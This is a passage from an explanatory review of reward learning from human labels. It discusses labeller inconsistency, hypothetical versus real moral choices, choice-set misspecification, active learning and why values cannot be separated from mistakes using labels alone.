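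Pooling many people's answers averages out individual changes if those changes are independent, but a narrow majority can still reverse. In one of the controversial cases, patient A received 52.9 per cent of all choices across the sessions. Given how often individuals switched, a poll of the same 52 people on a single day would typically differ from that figure by about four percentage points, so patient B would win on some days even if nobody had changed their considered view.

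### Does the way people decide drift too?

Repeating a case shows whether a participant's answer to it changes. To see whether the way participants decide also changes, both teams fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for new pairs of patients.

In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, models fitted to the same person's answers in two different sessions agreed on 80 per cent of pairs on average. Models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent, so by this measure participants resembled their earlier selves only slightly more than strangers. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated participants who always applied one fixed rule, and the models of their two sessions agreed on 89 per cent of pairs. The researchers take the gap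 between 80 and 89 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated participants never made mistakes, and a real person with constant values who sometimes did would also fall below 89 per cent.

Keswani and colleagues corrected their comparison for chance agreement:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

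If two session models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the score is 0.6. Scores tended to be lower when more time passed between sessions, but the rank correlation was weak (−0.12).

A better test of drift is whether a model trained on one session gets worse as time passes. Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on both kinds of stability. For the 153 people in the less stable half on both, prediction errors rose with the number of questions since training in models trained on three of the four sessions tested. Steady random error would make predictions equally bad throughout, so something was changing. It may not have been the participants' values, because growing boredom could also have made later answers noisier and harder to predict.

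These 153 people were also harder to predict overall. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was only 5 points, though this model did worse for all groups. Part of the gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time, a model that has learned that answer perfectly will still be wrong that often. A high error rate shows that the person's next answer is hard to predict, but not necessarily that the model has learned their values wrongly.

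### Answers with no preference behind them

The kidney studies assume that people have some view about each pair, even if it wavers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that this is true of many RLHF labels. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They divide labels into four types, shown here with one labeller's scores out of 100 for the same chatbot answer on different occasions.

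| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all; the person answers because the task requires it | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
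| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or another failure of the task | A reply that merely repeats the question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, for cases where one person had scored identical answers to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average difference of 35 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and one as a genuine preference.

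These proportions cover only inconsistent answers, so they do not measure how many labels in a whole dataset are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They judged that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, so all 18 cases with generic content predictably ended up as non-attitudes. But someone irritated by canned greetings might have meant the score of 10, and might also have meant the 100 if they gave it in a better mood. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

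The paper is also unclear about how common inconsistency is. For PRISM, its main table lists 20 per cent of 683 pairs of similar items as inconsistent, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives 55 per cent of 43,933 pairs.

### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues turned to *PluriHarms* for evidence about wording. In that paper, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a question about trafficking children as an example of 100, and told people to use their own values in between.

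No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three of them to be the same request in different words. In 17 per cent of the comparisons on these three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

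A single researcher judged whether two wordings made the same request. One pair treated as equivalent is about finding weaknesses in an app. The first version adds "without exploiting them", while the second asks for "detailed steps", which a careful labeller might well consider riskier. That pair and the reactor pair accounted for most of the large differences. On the third pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5 per cent of people gave answers more than 30 points apart.

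Across all seven pairs, the paper counts 240 of 673 comparisons as inconsistent because the scores differed by at least 15 points. But in four of the pairs, the researchers considered one prompt worse than the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, the labeller gave that prompt the higher score, as expected, in roughly 106 of the 240 comparisons. The 17 per cent figure is better evidence of sensitivity to wording, although it is based on three pairs.

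### Do inconsistent labellers see less harm?

If inconsistent labellers also lean in one direction, their errors will not cancel out as random errors do. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. They conclude that a reward that weights all labellers equally will be too permissive.

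This result comes from a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't use repeated answers. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. They divided the variance of a person's scores within a theme by the variance expected among random sets of that person's scores. A low ratio means someone gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, which the paper treats as consistency.

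A labeller can also have a high ratio because they distinguish between requests on the same theme. Li and colleagues deliberately built a dataset that ranges from benign to clearly harmful prompts, so a single theme may contain very different requests. Suppose one person asks how to support a friend who self-harms and another asks for methods of self-harm. A labeller who scores these requests 10 and 90 for harm will have a higher ratio, and a lower average harm score, than one who gives both 90 because the topic is alarming. The 13-point difference might therefore arise at least partly because some labellers judge the request and others judge its topic. If so, removing the "inconsistent" labellers would remove some of the most discerning ones.

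The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent labellers changes the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. Seventeen verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen out of 150 prompts would be 11 per cent, and the paper does not explain how it reaches 18.6.

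Majority verdicts in the PluriHarms dataset flip easily because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64 per cent of its prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small shift in scores can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on the filtered labels, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Replies to the critics

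Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better screening for careless labellers would not eliminate the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits also explained little of the variation on their measure, so unreliable labellers would be hard to screen out in advance. The slower responses in the kidney study also suggest that inattention is only part of the cause.

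The four types need different treatment, and a single noise model obscures this, even a richer one such as a model that gives each labeller a separate error rate. A noise model that identified non-attitudes would automatically stop them from affecting training. It would give them an error rate of 50 per cent, which in the flip formula from the previous section makes the penalty the same whatever the reward model predicts. Sensitivity to wording is harder to handle, because a labeller's error rate cannot capture a mistake that depends on how the question is phrased.

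A more practical objection is cost. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would add $250. The repeats would detect the most erratic answers but not a labeller who consistently misunderstands the instructions. The researchers answer the objection that existing methods already work well enough by arguing that some inconsistencies are systematic and may not average out. They accept that the effect on trained models still needs large-scale study.

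### Fatigue or a change of mind?

Response stability ignores the order of the answers. Suppose two people each see a kidney case twice in each of five sessions. The first chooses A both times in sessions one to four and B both times in session five. The second chooses A once and B once in each of sessions one and three, and A both times in the other sessions. Both score 80 per cent, although the first pattern looks more like a change of mind and the second more like noise.

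Even the first pattern is ambiguous, because the person may have grown tired by session five and started using a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues found that participants with stable answers came to rely on fewer features of the patients over the sessions. Fatigue could explain this, if people saved effort by looking only at what mattered most to them. But people may also work out what they value by making choices, in which case the simpler rule is the more considered one.

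The participants who were unstable on both measures kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may have preferred to consider every case afresh. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot answer such questions from choices alone, because choices do not record why a person changed.

Further evidence could help distinguish between some of these explanations. If a person answered differently because they were tired, the change should fade once they are rested, while a considered change should last. A person who has changed their mind should also be able to look at both answers and say which one they stand by and why. The kidney studies covered days or weeks and did not ask people to explain individual changes, so their instability figures include both considered changes and lapses.

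### Which answer should the reward follow?

A developer with conflicting answers from one person has at least four options. The first is to keep the earlier answer, which happens by default when a project collects labels only once. This makes sense if later answers come from tired people taking shortcuts. But if people learn what they think by working through cases, the reward will reflect views they have since improved on.

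Keswani and colleagues cite methods that give a person's recent choices more weight. These methods suit someone whose values have developed, but they would also treat a passing mood as a change in values.

Ordinary reward modelling pools all the labels and averages over them. If someone chooses A eight times and B twice, A gets a reward about 1.4 higher than B's. This is a reasonable summary if the person wavers at random around a mild preference, but a poor one if they firmly chose A five times, thought again and firmly chose B five times. A and B then get equal rewards, although the person was never indifferent between them.

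The remaining option is to follow the answer that the person endorses on reflection. For people who deliberate afresh over each case, Keswani and colleagues suggest showing them where their answers conflict. This option comes closest to respecting considered changes of mind while discarding lapses, but it takes more of the labeller's time. The developer must also decide what counts as adequate reflection, and the labeller might later change the new answer too.

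After reflection, someone may also conclude that neither patient has the better claim to the kidney. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person can alternate between the two patients while holding a stable view. The choice still matters to the patients, however. If the reward scores them equally, whatever breaks the tie determines who gets the kidney, and the labeller has expressed no view on what that should be.

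## Is an answer about an imagined case a good guide to a person's values?

An answer about an imagined case is a partial guide to a person's values. When researchers compare people's answers about imagined dilemmas with their choices in real ones, the answers predict the choices weakly or, at best, moderately. But a mismatch doesn't prove that the person misreported their values. Someone who says that nobody should hurt a stranger for money, and later hurts one for money, may have described their values correctly and then failed to live up to them.

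Written dilemmas present outcomes as certain when they would be uncertain in a real situation. In the usual trolley problem, five people will certainly die if nobody acts. A person at the lever would wonder whether the five might jump clear. If they have a 90 per cent chance of escaping, staying on course harms half a person on average, while diverting the trolley still harms one. A reward model that learned from the certain version, with no information about probabilities, would divert the trolley anyway.

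A written case also omits most of what a bystander would see and hear, and the labeller faces no consequences for either answer. It usually offers two options, so a labeller who would have done something else still has to pick one.

### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a trolley problem in a laboratory. Each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The students learned only afterwards that the machine never delivered a shock. In the laboratory, 192 students made this choice. Another 83 read a description of it and said whether they would press the button.

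Of the readers, 34 per cent said they would leave the current alone, but only 16 per cent of the people in the laboratory did so. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for pressing the button is higher than the reward for leaving the current alone by 0.66 if inferred from the written answers, and by 1.66 if inferred from the real choices. A new consideration worth 1 against pressing would therefore reverse only the preference inferred from the written answers.

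The students had also rated ten ordinary hypothetical dilemmas. Among those who read the mouse case, students who approved more of sacrificing one to save several had higher odds of saying they would press the button (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no association). In the laboratory the ratio was 1.35, which chance could easily produce. But students in the laboratory who were more comfortable with sacrifice in the hypothetical dilemmas had fewer doubts about their choice and felt less discomfort.

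Evans and Brandt objected that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't establish a difference between the groups. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019) accepts the point and adds that the test had less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. So it remains unclear whether the ten ratings predict imagined choices better than real ones. The objection does not affect the gap between 34 and 16 per cent.

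Another weakness is that the laboratory students were, on average, 55 per cent sure that no shock would follow. They were unsure about the shock when they chose, while the written version stated it as a fact. Still, most felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results.

To explain why people are readier to press a real button than an imaginary one, Bostyn suggested in Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018) that people answering a hypothetical can pick the most socially acceptable option because they won't have to live with the consequences. The original paper offers this kind of explanation only as speculation, alongside the possibility that people with no experience of such situations misjudge what they would do.

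### Money, pain and real volunteers

Students in the mouse experiment had nothing to gain from either choice. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) set people's own financial gain against someone else's welfare. According to Bostyn and colleagues, people were more willing to hurt others for profit when the choice was real than when they imagined it. In the mouse experiment, by contrast, real choices minimised harm more often than imagined ones, so a developer can't correct hypothetical labels with one standard adjustment.

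In a second study, the more context FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people about the imagined problem, the closer their answers came to what people did in reality. A developer could therefore forecast behaviour better by describing cases more fully. But in this experiment the more accurate answers were closer to hurting someone for money, which most developers don't want a reward to encode.

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used people instead of mice. Across two studies, 794 participants chose whether to let two of the researchers' confederates receive painful electric shocks or to shock a third one instead, and this time the shocks were real. Participants' answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas predicted these decisions "moderately", according to the abstract. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection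 "only very modest".

Answers about imagined cases can partly predict choices with real stakes years later. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, went back to 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier. In the new version, the trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonuses instead of lives. Each person made 15 choices, and a random draw decided which would determine real payments. People who had always minimised deaths in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses in every scenario where the numbers on the two tracks differed.

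Many of those scenarios had an empty track, so they involved no moral conflict. When Dickinson analysed only the scenarios with something to lose on both tracks, the advantage fell to 7 points, and the evidence for it was weak. A developer would most want to use hypothetical answers to settle these conflicts. The study's low stakes also limit what it can show about serious harm.

### The option nobody offered

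Participants in the human shock study faced their dilemma twice. By the second time, they had watched some of the volunteers receive shocks while the others were spared. About a third reversed their decision, mainly to share the pain more equally. Bostyn adds that a person's first choice gave no information about their second. Most people could still have chosen the same way twice. If four in five people choose to shock the single volunteer each time, and the two choices are unrelated, they will differ 32 per cent of the time.

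Unlike the first round, the second let participants share the harm, and some did. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." Another did not want to be responsible for selecting a victim and preferred to leave the choice to fate.

Suppose a labeller who wants the pain shared chooses to shock the single volunteer in the first round and the pair in the second. A reward model that scores each round without any history receives one label favouring each option, so it gives them equal rewards. It would do the same for a labeller who didn't care who was hurt. If the case description included who had already been shocked, the model could learn the first labeller's rule. Most written dilemmas don't describe earlier events, so labellers can't use them to express a view about fairness over time.

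The kidney studies likewise required people to choose one of two patients, even if they would have preferred a lottery. A third answer, "I can't decide", would record some of what is lost in a forced choice, but the developer would still have to interpret it. Counting it as half a vote for each patient makes sense if the labeller thinks the two patients have equal claims, but less sense if the labeller thinks the information is inadequate or objects to ranking patients by these features at all, because that labeller hasn't said whether the claims are equal.

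### Options the person never considered

A related error can arise even when a choice is real and freely made. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shop that sells two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking one with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

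The shopper's choice set contains the options they could actually have chosen, given what they noticed. Choice-set misspecification occurs when the learner assumes a different set. For example, the robot might start with two equally likely hypotheses, that the cheap pack's reward is higher by 2 or that the flashy pack's is. If the robot assumes the shopper considered both packs, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the flashy purchase a probability of 12 per cent under the first hypothesis and 88 per cent under the second. One such purchase therefore raises the robot's confidence that the shopper prefers flashy packaging from 50 to 88 per cent, and three raise it to 99.8 per cent. If the robot knew that the shopper had seen only one pack, its confidence would stay at 50 per cent, because choosing the only available option is not evidence of a preference.

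Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person showing a robot how to cross a grid containing lava. The person took "goal" to mean the end of the route, and so considered only routes that finished there. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. It therefore inferred a badly mistaken reward from the long, lava-crossing route it was shown. When it acted on that reward, it scored 0.67 less than it would have if it had assumed the right set of routes, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

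In randomly generated tests, the typical mistake of this kind left the robot's performance unchanged. Mistakes cancel out on average when the person would give the same demonstration from either of two choice sets and each set is equally likely to be the person's set or the one the robot assumes, because swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain. The largest losses occurred when the person had overlooked the best option and each set contained options missing from the other. In the most extreme case, the robot treats the person's feedback as the worst possible for the true reward and moves strongly towards the opposite reward.

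These experiments used demonstrations, where the robot has to guess what else the person could have done. Comparisons can have a similar problem, even though the developer knows which two options appeared on the screen. A labeller who overlooks the sentence that makes one answer dangerous is in much the same position as the shopper, and so is one who answers with a third option in mind. For example, a labeller might choose to divert a train because they imagine shouting a warning to the person on the other track. In both cases, the learner will treat the choice as a preference between the options as written.

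### Which questions get asked?

The developer can also influence the reliability of hypothetical labels by deciding which cases to invent. In ReQueST, the search for each imaginary trajectory τ maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here J measures how useful a label would be by one of the four criteria, such as disagreement between the networks, and p is the likelihood of the trajectory according to the world model. The developer sets λ, the weight on realism. Reddy and colleagues warn that if λ is zero, the search can produce clips that users can't understand and that would rarely occur in practice. If λ is too high, the search avoids the interesting cases.

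The trolley problem illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the dilemma has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and an ordinary scene 1 in 100. Suppose also that two of the four networks classify diverting the train as good with near certainty, and the other two classify it as unsafe. ReQueST's measure of disagreement is then about 0.69 for the dilemma, and it is zero for the ordinary scene if all four networks agree. The dilemma has the higher total only if λ is below about 0.15, and above that the search never selects it for labelling.

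A low λ allows questions about rare cases, but it also means asking the labeller about less familiar situations. If Bostyn and colleagues are right that inexperience distorts hypothetical answers, the rarest cases will yield some of the least reliable labels. The labels that contractors gave to imagined apple-collecting clips for Rahtz and colleagues don't provide much evidence either way, because the contractors' instructions defined the right answer.

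### When the best questions are the hardest

Active learning methods use earlier answers to choose the next question. One common version picks the comparison where the prediction of the person's preference is least certain. These are often the comparisons the person finds hardest, too.

Unpredictable answers to difficult comparisons aren't necessarily a problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one label gives about the difference in reward between two options is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. This equals 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.045 when the difference is 3, so the label for the even choice is more than five times as informative, even though it is harder to predict. But the calculation assumes that the person has a fixed reward and that their inconsistency follows the model.

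Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who break such assumptions and compared two forms of active learning with random questioning. When answers varied more on close choices, the Bayesian form, which tracks its own uncertainty, still learned faster than random questioning. When the simulated person's underlying preferences varied from question to question, active learning kept its advantage only if the variation was small.

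The simulations also included people who changed their preferences once, after answering some initial questions. Some simplified their rule, some added considerations and others replaced it. With few features, Bayesian active learning recovered and overtook random questioning soon after the change. With many features and a drastic change, both forms of active learning did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse. Their questions served to refine an estimate of preferences that the person no longer had, whereas random questions don't depend on earlier answers.

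A poor model of how people decide also removes the advantage. If someone follows a short decision tree, such as "children first, then years of life gained", a learner that assumes a weighted sum of features can at best find the closest weighted sum. It still makes many errors, however carefully it selects its questions.

Real labellers probably have a mix of these problems. In the kidney studies, people wavered most on close choices, which Bayesian active learning tolerates, but some also seemed to change the weights they gave to different features. The simulations can't show how much of each problem a particular project will have. A developer could choose some of the questions at random to check whether the targeted ones were still helping.

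### Is behaviour the right standard?

The experiments with mice and money test how well hypothetical answers predict behaviour. But a developer usually wants to know what a machine should do, which may differ from what the labeller would do in its place. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, similarly argue that few of us ever face a trolley-like situation, but we do judge those who face one. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, also defend research on moral reasoning regardless of how well judgements match behaviour.

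Even in an imagined case, judging whether an action is acceptable is a different task from predicting whether one would do it. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas*, gave 240 people 24 dilemmas and asked either whether an action was acceptable or whether they would do it. A close relationship with the potential victim influenced what people said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. The wording of the question therefore determines which kind of answer a developer collects. For a system that dispatches ambulances, the judgement of acceptability is the better label, since the public would not want the system to learn how strongly its labellers favour their own relatives.

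The same argument applies to the money experiment. Temptation affected the real choice but not the calm answer given in advance, and most people would probably want a machine to follow that answer. But a real situation can also add information. Someone who sees the five mice may understand what leaving them to the shock involves better than someone who reads the number five. The students also could not profit from either choice, so behaviour in the mouse experiment is stronger evidence of what they valued.

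Even that claim is uncertain. Bostyn observed that students who pressed the real button often seemed apologetic afterwards. They may have regretted the choice, or thought it right and still felt bad about the mouse they had singled out. Because different students took the written and real versions, the researchers could not ask anyone which of their two answers they stood by.

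## Can the learner tell a person's mistakes from a person's values?

A learner cannot tell a person's mistakes from their values using labels alone. Each label depends on what the person values and how reliably they act on those values. The learner observes neither, and different combinations of the two can always explain the same labels. To separate them, a developer has to assume something about how people make mistakes. Some of these assumptions are ordinary psychology, but others commit the developer to a position on a moral question.

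### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers a person's reward from what they do. They divide a person into two parts. The reward R is what the person wants, and the planner p is whatever turns wants into actions, including every bias and limitation. Together they produce the policy π, a full description of what the person does in each situation:

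$$p(R) = \pi$$

The learner observes π and needs R, but it doesn't know p either. The problem resembles recovering one of two numbers from their product.

Labelling is also behaviour, so the same division applies. Suppose a labeller compares pairs of treatment plans and always marks the familiar plan as better. Each row of the table explains these labels perfectly.

| How the person chooses | What the person values |
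|---|---|
| Picks the plan with the higher reward | Familiar plans |
| Picks the plan with the lower reward | New plans |
| Picks the familiar plan whatever the rewards | Anything, or nothing at all |
| Picks the familiar plan from habit unless the new one is far better | Patients' health, which the new plans improve slightly |

The one-line proof is that for any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour, so every reward fits. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. In the trolley example, by contrast, one well-chosen hypothetical query removed the ambiguity.

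A system that confuses a person's mistakes with their values can do very badly. Its regret is the reward it loses by not acting in the best possible way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, there is some reward that fits the person's behaviour and under which the system's regret is at least half the largest possible.

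When feedback leaves several rewards equally plausible, a cautious system could plan for the worst case by maximising performance under the least favourable one, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This makes sense if the candidate rewards broadly agree. But if both R and −R are candidates, an action worth 1 under R is worth −1 under −R, and the opposite action is worth −1 under R and 1 under −R. The safest policy is then to choose between the two actions by tossing a coin. Worst-case planning is useful only after some assumption has ruled out R or −R.

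Nobody consistently picks what they like least, as a planner that minimises reward would, but opposite rewards can also explain the same act with ordinary planners. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and believe, from the cards, that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confident play, that his hand is even stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but each explains her call when paired with the matching belief.

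### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward.

Any pair that fits can reproduce the person's behaviour, since running the planner on the reward does exactly that. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because each adds only a line or two of code to that description:

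- The person wants nothing, and the planner is just a record of what they do.
- The person is perfectly rational, and wants only to do whatever they in fact do.
- The person always does what they most dislike, and most dislikes whatever they in fact do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation has to be longer because it also includes the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the buyers would have to specify by how much. A rule of choosing shorter programs would therefore select an absurd explanation over a sensible one.

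They call this last step a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. The reversed reward is a problem even without the conjecture. If you put a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner in a sensible pair, the predicted behaviour stays the same. The two programs have nearly the same length in any ordinary programming language, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer a person's values to their exact opposite.

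### Two labellers with the same labels

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reaches a similar result for the comparisons used in RLHF. In Xing's model, the lead that the Bradley–Terry formula infers from a labeller's choices is

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in reward the labeller would see after careful thought, β is the attention they give it, and η is a default, such as a pull towards the familiar option.

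Suppose one labeller thinks on reflection that the familiar plan is better by 1, because she values continuity of care. With full attention (β = 1) and no default, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time. Another labeller thinks on reflection that the new plan is better by 1, but habit pulls him towards the familiar one by 2, so he also chooses the familiar plan 73 per cent of the time. The reward model learns from either labeller that the familiar plan is better by 1, even though the second labeller's values favour the new plan.

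The problem would not show up in the data. Xing shows that a consistent preference for familiar formats fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a test of the model's fit will not detect it. Xing also proves that, with suitable defaults, any candidate reward is compatible with any set of choice probabilities, and concludes that a larger neural network alone cannot solve the problem.

When labellers pay little attention to a difference between two answers, the learned lead shrinks, much as it does when labels are randomly flipped. Suppose two answers differ by 2, but the difference is hard to notice, so β is 0.1. The learned lead is then only 0.2. As a result, a dangerous flaw that few labellers notice looks like a trivial one.

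When labellers' attention varies between pairs, the learned ranking can be wrong even though most labels for every pair are correct. In one of Xing's examples, the true order from best to worst is A, B, C. Suppose labellers choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent, and B over C 88 per cent, because C's flaw is obvious only when C is compared with B. If each pair is compared equally often, B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons and A only 60 per cent, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

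Uneven attention sometimes produces inconsistent votes, as with those three percentages, which no single set of scores can reproduce. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. They accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the votes' log-odds, while chance alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it may have a cause other than uneven attention, since the votes combine many people and prompts.

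Other kinds of label can resolve some ambiguities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats the reward of an answer as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Comparisons cannot determine both, because doubling all the means and all the spreads leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper proves that two further labels per answer are enough, each recording whether the answer exceeds a fixed standard of quality. If 84 per cent of judgements put an answer above a threshold of 0 and 50 per cent put it above a threshold of 1, then its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. These labels describe the labellers' judgements more completely, but the developer still cannot tell from them whether a shared leaning towards the familiar is a habit or something the labellers value.

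### How much does a wrong labeller model cost?

If assumptions about how people behave are unavoidable, developers need to know how accurate those assumptions must be. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this question for learning from demonstrations. They examine how far the inferred reward is from the true one when a person behaves differently from what the learner assumes, and they give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer.

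The pessimistic theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. However small the permitted difference between the person and the model, there is a possible person within that limit whose reward the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by changing the learner's model only in tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset. For instance, the person might greatly overvalue one narrow range of steering angles, but only if their true reward is low. Because the range is narrow, the person and the model are almost identical overall. But if the dataset consists of an action from that range, the learner treats it as evidence of a high reward.

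Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions. Their optimistic theorem excludes it with two assumptions, and then gives the bound

$$\text{average squared reward error} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average model error}$$

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, averaged over the situations the person faces. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.01, the average squared reward error is at most 0.04. Halving the model error halves this limit.

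One assumption behind Hong and colleagues' bound is that a single reward fits the data best when the learner uses the correct model of the person. This assumption removes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and Hong and colleagues say they set identifiability aside. The bound therefore applies only once the person's behaviour has a correct division into planner and reward.

The other assumption is strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward, must bend downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Hong and colleagues give the example that someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream should never switch to vanilla because the reward of chocolate has risen. They also give a counterexample, a small grid where moving up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

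The assumption excludes some ordinary labellers too. If a labeller flips 20 per cent of labels at random, the log-probability of choosing an option levels off as its reward falls, instead of bending downwards. The theorem then gives no guarantee, although the error may still be moderate.

Hong and colleagues simulated people with specific biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence in their control over events. The error in the inferred reward rose gradually as the biases grew. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and had the learner infer the pad's position. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate improved as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards their actual behaviour.

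### When irrationality helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some irrational people reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational person does, provided that the learner models their irrationality correctly. In their driving simulation, a car has to merge into traffic, and the driver may have any one of four rewards. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the manoeuvre reveals almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them. Watching this driver gives the learner about half of the information it needs to identify the reward. A labeller's inconsistent answers are likewise informative, because under the Bradley–Terry model they show how strong a preference is.

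The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model of the person. Chan and colleagues simulated people with several biases and had the learner assume noisy rationality, meaning that people usually choose the better option and err at random, as in the Bradley–Terry model. This assumption did much more harm than the differences between the biases. In one case, a person heads for a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger, more distant one. The learner concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as valuable as the distant one.

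Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour. If it considers four rewards equally likely and has no evidence, its log loss on the true reward is 1.39. If it becomes confident in a wrong reward and gives the true one a 5 per cent chance, its log loss rises to 3.0.

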